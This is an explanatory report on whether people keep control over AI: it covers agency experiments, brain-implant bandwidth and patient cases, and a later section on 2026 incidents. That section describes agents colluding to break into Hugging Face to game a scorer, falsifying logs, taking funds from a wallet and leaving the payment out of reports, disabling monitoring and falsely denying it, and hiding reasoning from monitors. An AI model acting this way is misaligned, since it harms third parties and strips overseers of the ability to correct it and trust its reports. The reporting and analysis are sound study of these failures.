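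It is less clear what binding measures. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* (2012) suggests that controlling when something happens could be enough to produce binding, whether or not the brain has predicted the result. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (2025) found that binding fell as people learned which actions work. Those people were gaining control, and people who perform better generally report a stronger sense of agency, so binding should have risen if it simply tracked control. Doctors could therefore learn rather little from a merged person's binding score about who was making her decisions.

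People can also feel a stronger sense of agency when a machine carries out fewer of their commands. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) had people use the left and right keys to steer a moving dot into a square. A delay in the dot's response made it hard to steer. In one condition the computer carried out every command. In the other it ignored mistaken commands, so the dot often didn't do what people told it to, but they got it into the square more easily. They reported a stronger sense of agency in the second condition.

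The participants felt in control, and they did have more control over getting the dot into the square, since they did so more reliably. But they had less control over each turn. They had also lost the ability to steer elsewhere, though they had no occasion to notice. The computer identified mistakes by where the dot was supposed to go, so if someone had decided to steer away from the square, it would have discarded the commands that expressed her decision. Until then, she would have had excellent results and a strong feeling of control.

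The aircraft experiment seems to show the opposite, since people reported less agency as the machine did more. This may be because the automation visibly took over parts of the job, whereas the computer in the dot experiment silently corrected people, who could still enjoy the success. The writing assistants were more like the computer in the dot experiment. A developer could design a system to make users feel in control, but that feeling would not show that they had any more control.

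### From short tasks to a lasting merger

Nearly all of these experiments lasted between a few minutes and a few hours, and participants could leave at any time. A person who merged with a machine would spend years with it. The AI's persuasive effect faded, which is somewhat reassuring about single conversations but is little evidence about a companion that makes the same case every day. Its influence might build up, or people might learn to discount it. Vaccaro and colleagues also say in their 2026 review that their estimates do not show how working with AI affects people's skills in the long run. A merged person would need some of those skills if she ever wanted to leave.

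The machines were also much weaker than a superintelligence. The program that judged hotel reviews was right 73% of the time, and GPT-3 is very old by the standards of 2026. Greater capability might ease some of the problems found in these experiments. A more capable copilot might be better at working out what its user wants, and so need fewer signals from her. An assistant that was both capable and aligned might notice that a writer had not finished thinking and wait for her. But a veto should become harder to use well as machines make fewer mistakes, because a larger share of the decisions people veto will be correct, unless people become better at spotting the mistakes that remain.

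A more fundamental limit is that experimenters usually supply the goal, because they have to if they want to count how often people reach it. Only the writing and persuasion experiments looked at whether a machine changes what people want or believe. They found modest changes, which most of the people affected didn't notice.

In a better test of merging, someone would use a copilot for months, until it had learned her habits, and researchers would then observe what happened when she wanted something out of character. Those occasions would hardly affect her average success rate, so researchers would have to score them separately.

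## Brain implants: how much they carry and how recipients fare

Musk argues that a faster link between brains and computers would let people keep up with AI, because people put out about 10 bits per second and computers a trillion. A few dozen people now have implants that link their brains to computers, so researchers can check part of his argument.

At 10 bits per second, a person awake for 16 hours puts out 576,000 bits a day, or 72 kilobytes. A link that carried a trillion bits per second would send that in less than a millionth of a second. However, the two speeds measure different things, because the link's speed includes all the data it carries, while the figure for people includes only choices that affect what they are doing. Streaming a film, for example, takes millions of bits per second, but hardly any of them record a decision.

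### Where the ten bits come from

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) collected measurements from nearly a century of experiments and contests. To calculate a person's output in bits, they worked out how many actions the person could have chosen in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task. Someone who picks one of 1,024 equally likely actions each second puts out 10 bits per second, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

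A fast typist produces 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. Each character carries only about one bit, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random letters. How hard they strike the keys doesn't count toward the information they produce, because it doesn't change the text.

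| Activity | Calculation | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 10 characters per second × 1 bit | 10 |
| Giving a talk in English | 160 words per minute, at 5 bits per word | 13 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.7 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising random binary digits | 1,467 bits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
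| Playing StarCraft at the height of a battle | 16.7 actions per second × 1 bit | 16.7 |

Their figure for the computer game Tetris is about 7 bits per second, but their own numbers give a higher rate. They allow 36 possible placements for a piece, which is 5.2 bits, and three to four pieces per second. That makes 16 to 21 bits per second, which is still much closer to 10 than to a trillion.

Speech seems to be faster. A survey of 17 languages estimated its rate at 39 bits per second, but that figure doesn't account for much of what a listener can predict from context. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to estimate how surprising each word was, given the words before it, and found that English conversation carries about 13 bits per second.

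Zheng and Meister think the limit lies in the brain, not the hands. A blindfolded cuber studies the cube and then solves it from memory, and the two stages take about equally long. If slow hands were the problem, studying should be much quicker than solving. Contestants in memory competitions don't have to move while they memorise, yet they are no faster. The nervous system also has ample capacity. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as a whole person does, and the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit more than a billion. People seem to follow only one train of thought at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider moves one by one. Zheng and Meister say nobody has a convincing explanation for this.

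They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, so he could use a telephone instead. Anthony Zador, the neuroscientist who wrote with LeCun about machines and dominance, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit. He was not involved in the study, though he is named in its acknowledgments.

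### Objections to the measure

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. They hold that controlling movement accounts for most of the information a person handles, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). Sauerbrei nevertheless called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025).

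In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, estimates that describing a person's posture would take about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints that can each take ten positions and change ten times a second. But people don't choose each of those positions. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) notes that someone solving a Rubik's cube decides which face to turn and leaves the grip and finger movements to practised habits and the mechanics of the cube. An implant that used those habits might control a robotic body very well, but it would not make anyone decide faster.

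Jiang raises a more serious difficulty. The measurements come from behaviour, so people might have a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that never reaches their hands or mouths. Jiang calls this an open empirical question. The memory contests are some evidence against such a stream, but they test how fast people take in information, and thinking might be faster.

Ten bits per second may be plenty for controlling a machine, since refusing a plan takes one bit. Understanding the plan takes far longer, because people read non-fiction at about 238 words per minute, a figure Xie and Alanwar cite. If a dispatching program gave the owner of a delivery company a 50,000-word plan, she would need three and a half hours to read it and a second to refuse it. An implant that let her refuse a thousand times faster would save her less than a second.

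### How an implant reads an intention

An electrode in the brain picks up the electrical pulses of nearby neurons. In the motor cortex, which helps control movement, many neurons fire faster when a person tries to move in a particular direction, even if she is paralysed. To calibrate the system, engineers ask her to try to follow a cursor that the computer is moving, and software learns which patterns of firing go with which directions. The software then uses those patterns to move the cursor for her. Neuralink's participants begin by trying to move a hand, but according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), after a few minutes they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want.

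Suppose one neuron fires 30 times a second when she wants to go right and 10 times a second when she wants to go left. In a tenth of a second, the software would detect about three pulses or about one, and chance could easily make the two look alike. With a hundred such neurons, it would detect about 300 pulses or about 100, and would hardly ever confuse them. More electrodes therefore make the reading quicker and more reliable, but they don't give her more options to choose from.

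This is why Jiang distinguishes between how much a device records, what software can decode, and what the user has chosen to express. The brain may prepare a word that the person then decides not to say. As devices read more, users have more to confirm or reject, so they again face the problem of approving a fast machine's work at human speed.

Reading people's choices may take a precise device even though they make those choices at a low rate. Angle compares the problem to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture of a car to read the few characters on its number plate.

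Researchers usually score cursor control by having the user click on highlighted squares in a grid. If the grid has *N* squares,

bits per second = log₂(*N* − 1) × (right clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds.

For example, each click on a grid of 36 squares carries about 5.1 bits. Someone who makes 45 correct clicks and 3 wrong ones in a minute scores 5.1 × (45 − 3) / 60, or about 3.6 bits per second. On a grid of 900 squares, a score of 10 bits per second means roughly one correct click per second. Ordinary computer use carries less information per click, since choosing between "send" and "cancel" carries at most one bit.

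### Cursor control

In 2017, *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* reported average scores of 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second for three people. Two of them had taken part in an earlier study and scored less than 1. Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, had reached 9.51 by July 2024, according to the fan site ElonX in *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*

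In January 2026, Neuralink said that people without disabilities score 8 to 10 with a mouse and that several of its participants had reached that range, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). One of them, Nick, scored over 10 in his first week.

| Interface | Bits per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfingers, which needs no surgery | 0.3–0.5 | Published experiment |
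| Electrodes in a blood vessel | About 1 | A competitor's estimate |
| Implants in three people, 2017 | 1.4–3.7 | Published study |
| Neuralink's best reported users | 9.5 to over 10 | Company figures |
| A mouse | 4.8–6.4 | Same experiment as Brainfingers |
| A mouse | 8–10 | Neuralink's figure |
| Connexus implant | Over 200 | Preclinical benchmark |

Scores from different tests are not strictly comparable. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports scores of only 4.8 to 6.4 for the mouse, well below Neuralink's figure for a mouse.

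*Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2026) reports a preclinical test of Paradromics' Connexus implant. The test measured how well the device reads brain activity and didn't involve a person choosing anything, so the result need not contradict Zheng and Meister. In *Think Fast*, Paradromics calls the rate more than 20 times the speed that Neuralink first reported, but Neuralink measured people choosing squares. Connexus may well record brain activity better than Neuralink's implant. Even if a person could put out 200 bits per second, a machine that put out a trillion would be five billion times faster.

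Arbaugh set his record when only about 15% of his implant's 1,024 electrodes, or roughly 150, were working. Paradromics, a rival of Neuralink, points out that Neuralink's rates of 4 to 10 bits per second resemble those of university devices with at most 256 electrodes, and treats this as a weakness of Neuralink's design. Similar rates would also be expected if the user limited speed more than the device did.

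Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* quotes Musk's forecast that Neuralink would exceed the speed record "by orders of magnitude in the years to come". Zheng and Meister will look right if users' scores level off near those of a computer mouse as implants improve, but they would be wrong if someone regularly chose among equally likely targets at 100 bits per second. So far, implants have brought some paralysed people up to the speed of an ordinary hand, and nobody has gone far beyond it.

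### Speech and typing

Speech implants record from brain areas that control the lips, tongue and throat, and decode what a person is trying to say. Zheng and Meister cite one that reached 62 words per minute. In 2024, a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, could speak through an implant at about 32 words per minute with about 97% of the words correct.

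Neuralink says some participants have typed up to 40 words per minute by imagining movements of ten fingers, with a letter assigned to each. By Zheng and Meister's method, that is about 3.3 bits per second, much less than the company's scores for cursor control. The two figures are compatible because English text is largely predictable, unlike the targets in the grid test, so each letter carries less information. Software can also guess the rest of a word or sentence, so words per minute may rise without the person contributing any more information. In January 2026, Neuralink said it had recently launched its own speech trial, called VOICE.

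Some systems can also decode words that people only imagine saying. In 2025, researchers at Stanford described one that stayed off until the user imagined a password, "chitty chitty bang bang". This lets users keep their thoughts private, as long as whoever runs the software keeps the password requirement.

### How many people have implants

Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026. On 25 November it announced that it had worked with more than 30 and that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a "pivotal" trial, called LINK, in people with ALS (Engadget, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, 2026). Pivotal trials produce the main evidence for an application to sell a device. The agency has not approved the implant itself, and Neuralink did not say how many people would take part or for how long (Silverman, *Elon Musk's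 Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, 2026).

Becker's Hospital Review reported that at the end of 2025 Musk promised high-volume production and almost entirely automated surgery in 2026. By its own counts, Neuralink added roughly ten participants between January and late November.

Neuralink said in January 2026 that it had recorded no serious adverse events caused by the device. With only 21 participants, this is weak evidence of safety. If the true risk were 13% per person, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no such event.

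### Writing information to the nervous system

Devices that send signals inwards have a longer history. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical pulses in the inner ear. Many recipients learn to understand speech, often after months of practice.

Restoring sight has been harder. Zheng and Meister, citing a 2020 review, write that everyone with a retinal implant remained legally blind. A newer implant called PRIMA has done better. The participants in a trial published in 2025 had lost their central vision to a retinal disease but kept some peripheral vision. After a year with the implant, 26 of the 32 people tested could read noticeably smaller letters than before. Neuralink plans to bypass the eye and stimulate the brain directly with an implant called Blindsight. In January 2026 Musk said it was ready and waiting for approval, according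 to LatestLY's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*.

All these devices replace a missing sense, and engineers know roughly what signal the eye or ear would have sent. Nobody knows how to write a plan or a skill into the brain. Part of the difficulty, Jiang explains, is that copying a pianist's pattern of brain activity into someone else would not help much, because the pattern suits her hands and her way of hearing and correcting mistakes. Stimulation might help the other person learn faster, but they would still have to practise.

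Merging would most need a link into the brain that lets a person grasp a superintelligence's reasoning, but this is the part with the least evidence behind it.

### Companies that want to avoid open surgery

If large numbers of healthy people are to merge with machines, they will want a method safer than opening the skull. Several companies are working on one, but they have mostly announced plans.

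Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, launched in January 2026 with about $250 million, much of it from OpenAI. It proposes to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, and to send and receive information with methods such as ultrasound that reach deep into the brain. At its launch it described this as long-term research and had no product to show. Subsense, a Californian start-up that announced $17 million of funding in 2025, wants to deliver nanoparticles to the brain through the nose and use them to pass signals in both directions. It would have to show that enough particles reach the right neurons, work there, and do no harm over many years.

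Conduit takes a less ambitious approach, recording brain activity through a headset while people type or talk and training AI to guess what they mean to say. In late 2025 it said it had collected about 10,000 hours of recordings from thousands of people. That is a very large collection, but its size doesn't show how accurate the guesses are.

Published results without surgery remain modest. In 2025, researchers at Meta decoded sentences from people as they typed, using a scanner that detects the brain's magnetic fields. They got about a third of the characters wrong on average, and about two thirds wrong with electrodes on the scalp. The scanner weighs about half a ton and needs a shielded room. The participants were also people who could type normally with their fingers.

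### Noland Arbaugh

An accident at a lake in 2016 left Arbaugh paralysed from the neck down. He used computers with a stick held in his mouth and felt he was a burden on his family. "I just draw in resources," he told the journalist Ashlee Vance for *The Merge*, "and give nothing out." On 28 January 2024, a surgeon removed a piece of his skull and a robot sewed Neuralink's electrode threads into his motor cortex.

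The implant let him play chess and video games, browse the web and send messages by thinking about where the cursor should go. He has since gone back to studying, this time neuroscience. Other recipients seem to value their implants too. According to The Debrief's *Neuralink's First Human Trials Mark One Year of Control Through Telepathy*, the first three used them on their own an average of 6.5 hours a day in one month.

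Within weeks of the operation, most of Arbaugh's threads had pulled out of his brain tissue, and he began to lose control of the cursor. He later said he had cried. Neuralink changed the software that interpreted the remaining signals, and he then beat his earlier scores. The company says it then changed its procedure, and that signals improved in 18 of the next 20 recipients. Even so, only about 39% of the second recipient's electrodes, or roughly 400, were working.

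The company's count of serious adverse events leaves out setbacks like Arbaugh's. It stayed at zero even though the threads of his implant came loose and he nearly lost the abilities he had the operation to gain.

Arbaugh gained a great deal of control in Chin and colleagues' sense, but his implant doesn't merge him with an AI. It reads signals about movement, although Vance writes of AI "fused right into his brain". If Arbaugh consults a chatbot, its answer still appears on a screen, and he reads it at the same speed as anyone else.

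His gains are also a poor guide to what a healthy person would gain. He went from using a mouth stick to using something like a mouse, and a healthy person can already use a mouse.

### A device that felt like part of its user

Rita Leggett, who had severe epilepsy, came closer to merging with a machine, at least in how she felt. About 15 years ago, she took part in an Australian trial of 15 people run by the company NeuroVista. Electrodes on the surface of her brain detected patterns that tended to come before a seizure, and a handheld device showed her whether her risk was low, moderate or high. She could then take medicine or get somewhere safe.

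She told the philosopher Frederic Gilbert that she and the device had become one, and that it had given her a confidence she had never had. Then NeuroVista ran out of money and asked participants to have their implants removed. She and her husband offered to remortgage their house to buy her implant, but she could not keep it. She was the last participant to give hers up, and described it as losing part of herself.

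The device was extremely slow by Musk's standards. A choice among three levels of risk carries at most 1.6 bits, and the level did not change every second. The feeling of being one with a machine therefore doesn't depend on a fast link. It seems more likely to have come from the device giving her information about herself that she needed and could not have got any other way. She also still made the decisions, because the device only warned her.

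Gilbert and his colleagues interviewed six of the participants, and not all felt this way. Some felt estranged from themselves because the warnings kept reminding them that they were ill. Since the same device affected people so differently, we can't infer from Leggett's experience how most users of a future implant would feel.

### Changes of self under deep brain stimulation

Leggett's device only read from the brain, whereas deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses into it, usually to treat Parkinson's disease. The pulses often relieve tremor and stiffness, but some patients say they no longer feel like themselves. In a 2006 French study of 29 people with Parkinson's, Michael Schüpbach and colleagues described several such patients. Their movement had improved, but some had lost interest in their work or were having trouble in their marriages.

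In 2014, doctors described a Dutch patient whose musical taste changed while he was receiving brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had never cared much for Johnny Cash, but with the stimulator on he wanted to listen to little else. When it was off, he went back to his old favourites. He was happy with his new taste, and it did him no harm. But the case suggests that a device can change what people want without their noticing anything wrong. This is a problem for the idea that a person merged with a machine would keep control by choosing the goals.

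Another Dutch patient, a man of 62 with Parkinson's disease, could move about when his stimulator was on, but he was manic and ran up debts. Turning it off left him calm and able to think clearly, but confined to bed. His doctors turned it off to ask him what he wanted, and he chose to have it on, knowing he would have to live in a psychiatric hospital.

Switching off the stimulator before asking him resembles the periods of disconnection that might let a person merged with a machine reconsider. But his judgement was not obviously freer when he was helpless in bed than when he was manic.

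Doctors publish cases like these because they are striking, so the published cases don't show how often such changes happen. Parkinson's disease and its drugs can also alter a person's character, and so can sudden recovery after years of illness. Gilbert and two colleagues argued in 2018 that claims about personality change rested on little direct evidence. The case of the man who liked Johnny Cash is better evidence than most, because his taste changed back when the stimulation stopped.

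### Dependence on whoever runs the device

Second Sight, an American company, sold a retinal implant called Argus II to several hundred blind people. Its users saw flashes of light that helped some find doorways or the edges of a pavement. Around 2020 the company ran short of money and laid off most of its staff, which left the patients, as Zheng and Meister put it, "carrying abandoned hardware in their eyeballs". They could no longer count on repairs or upgrades, and one user whose external equipment broke had to hunt for spare parts.

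Second Sight and NeuroVista were small companies that ran out of money, as companies trying something new often do. Neither set out to exploit anyone. Arbaugh depended on Neuralink in the same way, and he recovered his abilities only because its engineers were there to rewrite the software. If the company had failed that spring, he would have been left with a poorly working implant and a mouth stick.

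An implant that did part of its user's thinking would make her even more dependent. When Argus II users lost their crude form of sight, they went back to the methods they had used before, but she could not do that if her own skills had decayed. The company could also send an update that made some thoughts easier to act on than others, and she might not notice, just as most users of opinionated writing assistants did not notice the assistants' bias.

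Contracts and laws could address some of these problems. Regulators could require companies to set money aside for maintenance, or to release their software and designs if they close. Trial participants could have the right to keep a device that works well. Leggett had no right to keep her implant, even though she was willing to pay for it with her house.

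## What deployed systems show about human control

Only a few dozen people have an implanted brain–computer interface, but hundreds of millions use AI systems, and AI companies now give agents much of their own work. Records of this use can show whether people stay in control of existing machines. In 2026 several agents entered computer systems without permission, which is evidence about active loss of control. Most were being trained or tested, not working for customers, but the systems they entered were real. Evidence about passive loss of control is more limited and comes mostly from the AI companies themselves.

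### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI used ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It left out some of the safeguards that it uses in its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. Most of the trouble came from an experimental model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

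OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Instead, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

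The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Many had worked out the answer they needed to submit but expected an automatic scorer to reject it because they had not found it in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues think the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had got its answer, so the attack did not help them.

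This fits the argument that almost any goal can give a machine a reason to seek access and resources, even if it has no drive to dominate. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, had a similar impression and said in a Fortune article (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene earlier. OpenAI gave most of these dates in its technical report:

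| Date | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | Agents carried on using the board |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to the test and its message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal service | Staff took the service offline, and tests resumed on 7 July |
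| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff stopped the test and linked it to the break-in the next day |

Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. The attack slowed because many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July and the remaining agents had not found what they wanted. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and replaced some of the access keys that the agents had obtained. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to a group of research computers. OpenAI stopped this second intrusion, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the experimental model.

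Chin and colleagues' requirements for control include a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which was the requirement that failed most clearly. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert two weeks before the break-in, so sensing partly worked, but the people deciding what to do poorly understood what the agents were doing. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the message board mattered, although their colleagues had seen signs of it in May. Whether an organisation will intervene matters more than whether it can, since staff could have stopped the test at any time and didn't.

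The agents also pursued a passing score, while OpenAI wanted an accurate measurement of their abilities. Training had given them some sense of limits, but it was unreliable. A few agents read the board, called the attack unethical and left. Another hesitated because the next step looked unauthorised, then went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI argues that its usual safeguards would have made a large difference. In later tests, models running with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also had a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and flags misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI says the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be generous, because OpenAI has since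 tuned its monitoring with the incident in mind.

The outside investigation is a useful check on only part of OpenAI's account. Wijk and colleagues spent six unpaid days at the company and looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine how OpenAI had responded to the earlier warnings. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from what they published, though the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

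### Cases that took longer to find

On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests. The earliest case dated from April. Faulty settings had let the models reach systems outside the tests, and harmful software from one model, Claude Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. Here too the testers misunderstood the situation, since they thought the tests were contained.

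OpenAI's public list of incidents had 19 entries by mid-October. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes four of them, all from June. OpenAI discovered three of these only in August or September. In one incident, a model needed money to finish a task, so it found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and paid from it. The damage was small because the wallet held test currency, but the model left the payment out of its report (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*). Another model, which was supposed to look up public information, entered an organisation's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows of unpublished data. A third took 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had at first refused its request.

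A second AI model graded the hospital task, but it did not consistently flag what the first had done. Developers use grades to train models, so if a grader misses successful cheating, training makes the cheating more likely. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, has suggested that OpenAI's agents learned to cheat in this way before the July attack. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training for its Claude Mythos Preview model. A later review found problems in over 10% of the model's active training environments, including some that offered chances to cheat, according to HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem*.

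In two cases from October, OpenAI's agents disabled monitoring, so the people in charge could detect less than they thought. According to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent doing a repair switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team because it treated an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to suppress them. Another agent, while moving a program to a new system, removed the program's monitoring to match an example, then told the user it had not. OpenAI says it has no "satisfying explanation" yet. A misread instruction could explain the missing alerts, but it does not explain the false denial.

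In September a group of outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on an old German wiki for software developers, which had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not made the episode public and promised rules for disclosing such behaviour.

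| Case | When it happened | Who brought it to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 9 days from its start until OpenAI made the link |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | Anthropic | At least three months for the earliest |
| Payment from a stranger's wallet | 26 June | OpenAI | Over two months |
| Suppressed security alerts | 3 October | OpenAI | Under a month |

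Nobody could have interrupted the payment from the wallet, because nobody knew about it until September. Delays in discovery may be getting shorter as companies look harder, but four cases are too few to establish a trend. Companies also choose when to search their old records, so a burst of disclosures in autumn doesn't necessarily mean that agents behaved worse then.

In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has tested the state's claim, and the number means little without a definition of losing control or a count of all the tests. By late September, OpenAI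 and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios article discussed in Parekh's newsletter (2026). Many of these episodes may be trivial.

Some later cases involved ordinary use. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* describes a test by NewCore, which sells security for AI agents. Two of xAI's assistants made 31 attempts in five days to get into apps on employees' accounts, and one kept trying after its owner had told it four times not to act on its own. NewCore has an interest in alarming people about agents, but in its test the limits on access blocked every attempt, including those made against the owner's instructions.

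On 18 November, OpenAI reported that an agent, after losing track of its earlier work, wrote programs that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that this behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions. If so, a safety measure caused behaviour that its designers did not foresee.

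### Pauses and the limits of monitoring

Besides publishing reports, companies have delayed training and releases. After the July attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of models it meant to release. That pause lasted two weeks, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. It paused training again in September, after an agent in training got past a restriction on internet access. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. Anthropic has delayed the early training of a recent model to strengthen safety, according to Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026).

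These decisions cost the companies money and delayed their work, so they are evidence against the view that competition will always stop companies from holding back. Aguirre's argument about racing implies there should have been fewer of them. But the pauses were temporary, and the companies decided when to end them. The pauses also followed incidents that had become public or soon would, so it is harder to know what a company would do about a danger that nobody outside it knew about.

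Stuart Russell told a conference in November that the world was already seeing significant losses of control, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. A United Nations scientific panel on AI describes loss of control as when people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. By that standard, OpenAI temporarily lost control of some agents. It did not constrain them between May and July, but stopped them once it understood what they were doing.

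The year's events give some support to both pessimists and optimists. Large numbers of systems far below superintelligence crossed limits that their developers had thought adequate. But OpenAI had often not switched on the safeguards that failed, or had not followed up on warnings. These failures seem to have resulted more from the company neglecting the control it had than from the systems being impossible to control.

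Recovery was also easier because the agents wrote down what they were doing in words that investigators could read, and hardly tried to disguise their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied had shown interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. But where the agents explained why, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. A system trying to hide from its developers would have been much harder to catch, and might have left no useful account of its motives.

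OpenAI responded to the July attack mainly by requiring much wider monitoring of its models' reasoning, but that reasoning may be becoming a less reliable source of information. OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its leading public model, had become harder to monitor. Some unreleased models are also increasingly able to hide their reasoning or produce misleading explanations that satisfy their monitors, according to HotNews.ro, which cites Axios's interviews with more than two dozen people.

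Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic fear the same, according to Axios. Portfolio points out that Axios gave no comparable measurements over time, so outsiders can't tell how fast oversight is falling behind, or whether it is. According to the Russian edition of *Inc.*, OpenAI announced in November that it would give METR and three other organisations access to its experimental models, training data and monitoring systems, which may soon let them check. OpenAI kept the right to withhold some material, and one of the four, Apollo Research, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance.

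### How people could lose control without a break-in

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors argue that people could lose control of society even if no AI system ever broke a rule. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
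2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in nearly all these roles, and anyone who refuses to use it falls behind.
3. In the economy, less income goes to wages. People have less to spend, so firms have less reason to make what they want.
4. In culture, AI systems create and select more of what people read, watch and talk about. Ideas can then spread even when they are bad for the people who adopt them.
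5. A state that gets its revenue from AI and its security from machines needs less from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them.
6. These changes reinforce one another. For example, firms that depend on AI can use their money to influence both laws and public opinion, which makes the changes harder to reverse.

The first step has some support from history. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes often pay less attention to their citizens. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it remains one. A state's dependence on its people is one source of their influence, and established institutions can be another. The second step is less certain, because it requires machines to replace people in nearly everything that gives people influence, including work that customers might prefer a person to do.

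The main objection is that people would have capable, aligned AI systems of their own, which could warn them about what was happening and help them protect their interests. People would also still have property and votes, so it is unclear why they would let themselves lose control.

Kulveit and his co-authors would answer that good advice to each person need not produce a good result for all of them. Suppose every delivery company has an aligned dispatching program that correctly advises its owner that keeping human managers will bankrupt her. The owners all follow this advice, and soon no company has anyone who could run it without AI. A law that bound every company could prevent this, so the objection is strongest while governments are still accountable to voters. It is weaker for people who own little and whose influence came mainly from their work.

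### What people would lose

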